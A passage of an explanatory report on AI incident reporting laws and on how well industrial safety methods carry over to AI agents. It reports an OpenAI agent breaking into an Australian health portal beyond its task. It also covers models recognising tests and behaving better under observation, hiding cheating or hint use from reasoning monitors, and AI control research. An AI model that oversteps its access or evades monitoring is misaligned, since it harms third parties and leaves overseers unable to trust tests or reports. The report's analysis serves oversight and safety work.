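A frontier model is one trained with a very large amount of computing, and its weights are the numbers that training produces. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York's final text adopts California's definition of a "critical safety incident", where an earlier version required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. DORA has applied since January 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The starting date of Article 73 is uncertain in the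 same way as that of Article 72.

The deadlines generally start when the company learns of the incident or its cause, so a company that monitors badly gets more time. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete first report and add to it later, and DORA builds this into its three reporting stages. Cruise could have used such an arrangement to report the dragging before it understood the cause.

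None of the three AI laws would help the invented hospital much. Its sepsis model is not a frontier model. If the model counts as a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and a death after a missed alert falls under European device law, which also allows 10 days for reporting. If nurses caught the lactate fault before anyone was harmed, the hospital would probably have nothing to report under Article 73, though the same fault might soon occur elsewhere. Reporting of near misses therefore remains mainly voluntary.

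### Ten incidents and eight criteria

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed criteria to identify which incidents would call for international coordination. They drew the criteria from existing laws and from practice in health, finance and other fields, then applied them to ten incidents.

The eight criteria form a flowchart. The first three are whether AI was a cause, whether the incident is within scope, and whether it belongs to a short list that always requires action, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. The other five are whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether cross-border damage is irreversible, and whether the incident was a near miss that exposed a wider weakness. The possible outcomes are escalating the incident, sending a milder alert or discarding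 the incident.

Five of the ten incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to a discard. A state-backed hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code led to immediate escalation. A near miss at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where researchers reached an exposed database in under three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens, led to an alert. OpenAI's failure to warn police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting led to a discard in the flowchart because Gomez and colleagues treated the AI as a possible means of detection, not as a cause.

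From the exercise and a comparison with the laws, they identify four causes of under-detection:

1. Some triggers require confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but never learn what that person did next. By contrast, World Health Organization rules require countries to report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill.
2. The laws assess incidents singly. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each might rate as moderate, but together they were severe.
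3. Some thresholds are hard to apply. A developer can't easily measure an "infringement" of fundamental rights in its logs. At the other extreme, California defines a catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which leaves out a breach that harms 10,000 people less severely.
4. The laws expect an incident to have a beginning and an end, but some harms continue at a low level across millions of users.

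DORA avoids some of these problems. It combines several measurable thresholds, such as more than 100,000 clients affected or a duration of more than 24 hours, and requires firms to add up related incidents with the same root cause.

The test provides limited evidence because Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents, designed the thresholds and judged the results themselves, so the outcomes show how their own flowchart behaves. The researchers didn't run the ten cases through each law, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. It is also unclear why the deepfake and psychological-harm cases were escalated on severity. That requires level 4 out of 5, yet the researchers report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm. The escalations seem to rest on a judgement about combined harm that the written scale doesn't support. The criticism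 of the laws is more convincing because anyone can check it against the laws' wording.

### Tolerances for continuing harm

Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, borrowed from finance, for harms that never stop. Banks expect some fraud every day and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Similarly, an AI company would report an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a continuing harm rather than its mere existence, since it would otherwise have to report all the time or never.

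They set out three steps for companies: agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, then set baselines and limits. Agreeing on categories is already difficult. OpenAI has published the share of users who show signs of mental health emergencies, while Anthropic has published how often conversations with Claude might undermine a person's own judgement, and the two measures only partly overlap. Even one company's categories can cause confusion. Gomez and colleagues say that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users are at risk of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI's figure of 0.07% covered only signs of psychosis and mania. The company gave a separate figure of 0.15% for signs of suicidal planning.

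Suppose a company checks a random sample of one million conversations each week and usually finds 700 with signs of severe distress. Chance would typically move the weekly count by about 26 in either direction, so the company might set its limit at 780, about three times that far above the usual count. A count of 800 would then trigger a report, although the share of conversations with signs of severe distress would have risen by only 0.01 percentage points.

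The choice of baseline matters more than the statistics. If the company resets it every month, a steady rise of 2% a month never crosses the limit but adds 27% in a year. A fixed baseline solves that problem, but 700 cases a week would still count as normal, and a company that started with a harmful product would have the most generous limit. Regulators could add an absolute ceiling. The Bank of England's rules are closer to this, since they require firms to define the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable.

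The invented hospital's limit of 42 missed septic patients a week already works this way, because it is based on the claim made for the model rather than on how many patients the model missed last month. The hospital can set this limit because it sees its own outcomes. For chatbots, Gomez and colleagues point out that the companies hold most of the data and have the least incentive to report, and argue that reporting should therefore be mandatory.

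### Eighty-four days to report the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal exercise. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed, and Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) gives the date OpenAI found the breach.

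| Date (2026) | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal (early on 19 June in Australia) | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing old training and test runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tips from the public | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email in a daily check | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 89 |
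| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |

The agent had found a way to make the server run commands without a password. It read parts of program files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The direct harm seems to have been small, but the portal stayed online with the weakness for 35 days after OpenAI learned of it, and anyone else who found the weakness could have exploited it.

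Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email after agent breached health* counts 84 days between the first access and OpenAI's email to Australia. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 30 to tell anyone in Australia. A 72-hour reporting deadline starting on 11 August, when OpenAI noticed the breach, would have brought the warning forward by 27 days, but only better monitoring could have shortened the first 54. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

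The four laws would probably not have required a report to Australia in any case. The breach didn't kill or injure anyone, the agent wasn't a high-risk system in use in the EU, and OpenAI isn't a bank. A report under SB 53 would have gone to California's emergency services office, not to the agency with the faulty server.

The Australian side also lost time, as staff read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday. Tom's Hardware reports that the inbox is prone to hoaxes. Services Australia rated the incident's impact as "low". The country's AI Safety Institute, which is in a different department, learned of the incident only on 19 September, after a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had told the institute. Before an incident, a developer can find out which office handles urgent reports around the clock. It should also telephone if nobody confirms receipt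 within an hour or so, much as an unanswered sepsis alert goes to the senior nurse.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it handled the response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He promised to immediately notify anyone affected by a breach and said the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Infobae reports that Kwon said this change let OpenAI notify the state of New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours. This is a single case reported by the company itself, but it suggests that faster detection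 can help companies report breaches sooner.

On 10 November 2026 Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a review of the breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* describes the outcome as a requirement for AI companies to report immediately when their models go out of control. However, EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review recommends that officials consider reporting deadlines, but creates no duty to report and sets no starting date. The government's statement also doesn't define when a model is out of control or specify a penalty for companies that fail to report.

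## Where the comparison with industrial safety fails

Failure mode analysis, event trees, alarm limits and near-miss programmes come from industries that run pumps, reactors and aircraft. Each method relies on some of the assumptions that engineers could safely make in those industries. Most of these assumptions also hold for a frozen sepsis model, but very few hold for a software agent.

### The system stays the same between inspections

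Nuclear plants test their backup generators about once a month. Suppose a generator develops a hidden fault once every ten years. A fault lasts half a month on average before a test reveals it, so the generator is out of order about 0.4% of the time:

$$\frac{0.1 \text{ faults a year} \times \tfrac{1}{12} \text{ year}}{2} \approx 0.004$$

The calculation works because the generator that passed its test in March is still the same machine in April, apart from a little wear.

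A frozen sepsis model doesn't wear, though the hospital around it changes. An agent may change every week, because its supplier can alter the model, the instructions or the tools. Pan and colleagues also describe systems that make lasting changes to themselves based on their own experience, and a deployer might never notice these changes. If the invented hospital tests its agent with planted forbidden tasks on the first of each month, and the supplier updates the agent weekly, versions the hospital has never tested will do about three-quarters of the work.

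The remedy is to test after every change instead of on fixed dates. When a self-updating system keeps a change, Pan and colleagues would treat it as a repair, with its own version number, new tests and, if the change is consequential, a person's approval. The hospital's contract can also require the old version to stay in use until the new one passes its tests. This delays urgent security fixes, so the contract needs a faster route for those. Well-run refineries already assess every modification before they use it, and Texaco's failure to do so properly at Milford Haven shows why these assessments are needed.

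### Barriers fail independently

In a common-cause failure, several barriers fail together for one shared reason, as when the storm at Duane Arnold damaged all six of the plant's power connections. Nuclear engineers measure how often this happens. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) uses US plant records from 1997 to 2015. In a typical pair of components, about 2% of failure events disabled both. In a group of three, about 0.5% disabled all three. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* also classifies what the components had in common, such as their design, maintenance or environment.

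The invented supplier has no such records. It estimated that a failed permission check leads to lasting harm with probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006, which assumes that the reviewer misses 30% of harmful changes whether or not the monitor has caught them. But a change that looks harmless to the monitor may look harmless to him too. If he misses 80% of the changes that the monitor misses, the probability is

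$$0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.016$$

Across 40 failed permission checks a year, expected harm rises from 0.24 cases to 0.64, or from one case every four years to about two every three. Testing the two barriers separately would not reveal this increase, because the reviewer's overall miss rate is still 30% if he misses 17.5% of the changes that the monitor catches.

The problem is likely to be worse if the reviewer is another language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

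Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. As a rough comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. Newer models may not be more varied, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors became more alike as models became more capable.

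*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested agents directly, in 18,000 tasks where one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran on the same small model, both failed in 90% of the tasks in which either failed. The comparable figure for the nuclear pairs is 2%. Giving the second agent a different model reduced the overlap, but choosing that model from another company didn't reduce it further. The 90% comes from a single model, and Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that measures like this one also depend on how often each agent fails. Even so, the gap is so large that a supplier shouldn't count two copies of one model as two barriers.

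Different models can also fail together if they read the same faulty evidence, as *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out. In the invented hospital, the monitor and the reviewer might both check a change against the same outdated code table.

Software engineers ran into this problem 40 years ago. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 people separately write the same missile-defence program. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They ran 48 programs on a million test inputs, and at least two programs failed together on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.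 Many of the programs drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle around them.

Redundancy still helped. A majority vote of three programs failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single program. But most of that gain is due to one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average for a single program falls to about 173. Voting therefore protects well against one bad program but much less against a mistake that most of the programs share.

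*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which three models read hazard warnings from official chemical records, and a vote among them did not clearly beat the best model alone. The test covered only nine substances, and the vote did slightly better than predicted for models that make errors independently, so shared errors don't appear in every set of models. Tunctürk and colleagues also point out that the step that combines the answers can fail. If it failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over even the second-best model.

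Shared errors are most dangerous when software calls a person only if its models disagree. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) observes that the software calls nobody if the models make the same mistake. In one triage system that Bhardwaj and colleagues describe, 57% of errors occurred while the models agreed. A deployer that relies on disagreement as a trigger should therefore also have people check a random sample of the cases where the models agree.

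The supplier's best option is to test all three barriers together on the same planted changes, as the hospital could with two monitors. Without such data, it knows only that the probability of harm lies between 0 and 0.1, the failure rate of its best barrier. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow such ranges by calculating the worst result consistent with the measured joint failures. The supplier should also base its barriers on different evidence. The rollback is probably the most independent of the three, because it reacts to missing laboratory results and doesn't read the agent's log.

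### Small failures predict large ones

Reactor engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown that has never happened at their plant because they know the main sequences of failures that could cause one. Valves and pumps fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates, and an event tree combines those rates. Nobody has a comparable account of how a software agent could cause a disaster. Its everyday failures, such as badly formatted output or a request that times out, may have different causes from a rare failure such as wiping a live database.

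Without small failures to reason from, the hospital has to rely on a long run of tasks in which the disaster doesn't occur. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent tasks without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, $n$ must be large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the limit used earlier for Cruise's repair comes from it. To support the claim that the agent wipes data less than once in a million tasks, the hospital needs three million tasks without a failure. At 10,000 tasks a month, that takes 25 years. A supplier with 300 such customers could collect the evidence in a month, but only by exposing all 300 to a version it had not yet shown to be safe. If the supplier then changes the agent, the count starts again. A single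 failure during the count raises the requirement to about 4.7 million tasks.

*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, concludes that statistical testing can't show that life-critical software fails as rarely as it must. Aircraft makers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Supporting that figure by testing would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Running several versions of a program in parallel doesn't solve the problem, they argue, because experiments can't show that the versions fail independently at such low rates. Regulators instead judge the software largely by how rigorously its makers developed and checked it, so even aviation has no measured failure rate for its most critical code.

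Combining barriers can reduce the testing needed to support a very low failure rate, but only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose 3,000 tasks show that the agent attempts a forbidden change less than once in 1,000 tasks, and 3,000 planted requests show that the gate lets through fewer than one in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one in a million after only 6,000 tests. Independence here requires the gate to stop the agent's real attempts as reliably as it stops the planted ones.

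Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, which means running tasks faster than normal use would, feeding in corrupted or hostile data, or breaking tools on purpose. Makers of electronic parts similarly test them at high temperatures and use a formula to convert hours of testing into years of normal use. Nobody has such a formula for agents, so a hostile test can show the hospital that a failure is possible and that the rollback works, but not how often the failure will occur.

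### There is time for a person to act

Nuclear regulators in several countries expect a plant to cope with the first 30 minutes of an accident without operator action, which gives the operators time to work out what is wrong. There is usually enough time with the sepsis model too, because the fast indicator reacts to a failed lactate feed within six hours.

Now suppose the agent's permission check has failed and the agent is writing a wrong code into the live system every two seconds. If an engineer takes 15 minutes to read the alert and stop the agent, all 400 laboratory codes will be wrong by then. Even if he takes only two minutes, 60 will be wrong.

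Slowing the agent down would help the hospital more than hurrying the engineer. If the agent could make only one live change a minute, just 15 codes would be wrong after 15 minutes. A legitimate update of all 400 codes would take nearly seven hours, but a hospital rarely needs one. The hospital could also hold every change for an hour before it takes effect, or require approval for the whole batch. Car designers can't rely on delays like these, so they have to automate the switch to a safe state.

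AI systems do not always act too fast for people to intervene. OpenAI detected the Hugging Face attack 11 days after its agents got out, so a person would have had plenty of time to act if the monitoring had worked.

### The component does not respond to being observed

A machine such as a pump normally runs the same whether or not an inspector is watching, but there have been exceptions. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and clean their exhaust only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The European Union now tests emissions on ordinary roads as well as in laboratories.

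AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming them to. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The best model scored an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

A model's recognising a test can affect the result, although it does no harm by itself. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

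The rule of three assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, so it is less reliable when an AI system can recognise tests. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action once in 1,000 tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those. In 3,000 tests, it then fails 0.6 times on average instead of three, and the chance that it passes all of them rises from 5% to 55%.

Testers can also read the model's written reasoning, but relying on it is risky because it can be incomplete. When Bowen Baker's team at OpenAI trained a model to avoid reasoning that a monitor would flag, the model sometimes kept cheating without writing about it. In another 2025 experiment, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints to the answers, and one Claude model mentioned a hint only 25% of the time when it had used one.

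It is less clear whether written reasoning is becoming harder to rely on. In July 2025, researchers from several leading laboratories warned that changes in training could destroy its value for oversight. That December, an OpenAI study found that most leading models were still fairly easy to monitor and that more reinforcement learning had not made this much harder. Deployers should treat readable reasoning as useful evidence that the next version of a model may not provide.

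Testers can address this problem by building their cases from real logs, so that tests resemble real work. Deployers can give more weight to measurements of actual use and choose barriers that work without the agent's cooperation. For example, the hospital's gate blocks a forbidden change whether or not the agent has recognised a test.

### Licensing, investigators and protected reporting already exist

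Near-miss methods work partly because industrial safety has institutions that collect the reports, compel answers and spread the lessons. The US nuclear regulator can shut down a plant. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but doesn't regulate airlines, so it can also criticise the agency that does. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA in confidence.

Some existing institutions cover AI in cars and medical devices, which is how Cruise and Waymo came to recall their software. These institutions mostly don't cover software agents. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, no jurisdiction beyond the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reports or even encouraged voluntary ones. The EU's reports can lead to individual investigations, but no authority has to combine or publish them. The California and New York laws don't require public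 disclosure either.

Suppose 50 hospitals replace the same laboratory software one after another, and each takes two days to find the lactate fault. At six extra misses a day at each hospital, 600 septic patients go without a warning. Notifying the other hospitals once the first finds the fault could prevent 588 of these misses.

Hospitals can build some of this themselves. In the US they can already report near misses to patient safety organisations, and a 2005 law keeps most of those reports confidential. Suppliers can collect near-miss reports from all their customers, though they have a commercial reason not to publicise them. But private arrangements can't give an investigator the power to demand records, which takes legislation. METR and Redwood, for example, could examine OpenAI's conduct only for the week that the company chose.

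### The debate over transfer

Nancy Leveson's school holds that system safety should transfer well to AI because it never depended on counting broken parts. Its hazard analysis method, STPA, doesn't multiply probabilities, so it avoids the miscalculations that shared errors cause in methods that do. In 2022, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argued for applying system safety to AI because harm arises from the whole arrangement of software, people and institutions, and because AI designers are repeating mistakes that safety engineers have already learned from.

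In 2023 Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on machine learning in industry and showed them FMEA and STPA. The researchers concluded that the methods could give useful structure to the assessment of social and ethical risks, but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. The interviewees were giving first reactions, and the study didn't measure whether either method reduced harm.

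Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, pointed out in 2023 that safety assessments depend on a defined operating envelope, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, but developers sell general-purpose models for almost any use. She proposed defining those conditions explicitly, as the driverless-car industry does. The invented hospital can do this because its agent only maintains links between computer systems. It is harder for the model's developer, who doesn't know what the next customer will do with the model.

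Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent theorist of AI risk, raised a more fundamental objection in 2022. Engineers normally learn from their failures, he argued, but if a sufficiently powerful AI fails in a way that kills everyone, nobody gets a second try. His argument concerns systems far more capable than a hospital's agent, and near-miss programmes are meant to let engineers learn before an accident happens. But those programmes help only if the dangerous behaviour first appears in a milder form that someone can see, and an AI that recognises when it is being tested might not show that behaviour during tests.

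Security engineers have a partial answer because they plan for an intelligent attacker who looks for the weakest point. They give each program only the access it needs, check every request and pay people to try to break in. William Young and Leveson extended STPA to security in 2014. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research applied similar thinking to AI models. They designed safeguards meant to work even if the model tries to defeat them, and tested them by having one team attack on the model's behalf.

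This answers much of the objection about observation, but it is less convincing when the possible attacker is already inside the system with valid credentials. Banks guard against dishonest staff by requiring two people to approve a large payment, but two copies of the same model are a poor substitute for two people.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Even if the methods transfer, they may not be enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written partly in response to Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents whatever their operators do. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and they are tightly coupled, so one event quickly leads to the next. Extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding interactions. Perrow didn't think every disaster was of this kind, and *AI Research Considerations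 for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that he blamed some on serious management failures.

He also saw a dilemma for managers. Tight coupling requires central control, so that everyone responds quickly in the same way, but complex interactions require local freedom, because only the people on the spot can see what is happening.

Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations that seemed to escape the dilemma, including aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and power grids. Staff in these high-reliability organisations worry about small failures, distrust simple explanations, watch daily operations closely and practise improvising when things go wrong. In an emergency, the person who knows most makes the decision, whatever their rank. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), these organisations combine freedom for operators with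 central goals that everyone shares. Thomas Dietterich argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that in high-risk work, people and AI must together function as a high-reliability organisation.

Each school chose cases that suited its view, with Perrow studying accidents and the high-reliability school studying organisations that had avoided them. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the safety record of US nuclear weapons, which looked like a success for the high-reliability view. He found a series of serious near misses and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted them better. In 2009 Leveson and colleagues criticised both schools for vague definitions, and the high-reliability school for confusing reliability with safety. A system can work reliably and still be unsafe, as Cruise's car was when it pulled over as designed.

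Waymo's failure during the San Francisco power cut fits Perrow's theory well. Asking a remote worker for confirmation was a sensible precaution for any one car, but it coupled cars that otherwise drove separately, because their requests all arrived at once.

The high-reliability view fits the GPT-4o update better. An organisation that deferred to expertise might have listened to its uneasy testers and delayed the release, and nothing about the technology prevented that.

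The Hugging Face attack supports both views. Nobody had designed the agents' exchange of messages, but OpenAI's staff had warnings in May and June. A follower of Perrow could reply that a company that stopped for every such warning would rarely finish a test. That is reasonable for the weaker signals, but it doesn't show that the accident was inevitable, because OpenAI could have delayed the July restart.

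Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies face the same pressures that preceded the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters. They warn that an organisation can comply fully with its safety procedures and still cause a catastrophe. The GPT-4o update, which did well in most of its tests, is a mild example. But three disasters can't show how often organisations under the same pressures avoid disaster.

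For most purposes, a hospital can follow both schools. It can follow Perrow by slowing the agent down and cutting the number of systems it touches, and follow his opponents by rehearsing shutdowns and letting a night nurse order one. The two schools disagree most over whether to use a system at all. If the hospital can't slow the agent down or keep it away from live clinical codes, it should take Perrow's advice, which is safer, and leave that work to people.

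### Which methods carry over

The conclusions below apply to software agents. A sepsis model with fixed parameters is an easier case, because it can't detect when it is being tested, it doesn't change between inspections, and it misses patients often enough that the misses can be counted.

| Method | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System-theoretic analysis | Carries over | It needs neither failure rates nor independent barriers |
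| Minimal permissions and an independent gate | Carries over | They work whether or not the agent cooperates |
| Limits on alarms | Carries over | They depend on human attention, which AI doesn't increase |
| Confidential near-miss reports | Carries over inside an organisation | Staff need the same protection, but few outside bodies collect the reports |
| Failure mode and effects analysis | Needs change | Many failures arise between parts, and scores expire when the agent changes |
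| Regular inspection | Needs change | Updates have to trigger the tests |
| Precursor scoring | Needs change | The analyst has to measure how often barriers fail together |
| Planted and accelerated tests | Need change | They must resemble real work, and hostile ones don't give a failure rate |
| Human intervention | Needs change | Approval or a delay has to come before the action takes effect |
| Reporting accidents one by one | Needs change | Some harms continue at a low level, with no single event to report |
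| Multiplying separately measured failure rates | Does not carry over | Similar models, and people who read the same evidence, make the same errors |
| Predicting disasters from counts of minor failures | Does not carry over | The causes may be unrelated |
| Proving very low failure rates by testing | Does not carry over | Each version would need millions of tasks |
| Standard failure rates for components | Does not carry over | Agents have no data sheets, and their rates vary with the task and the version |
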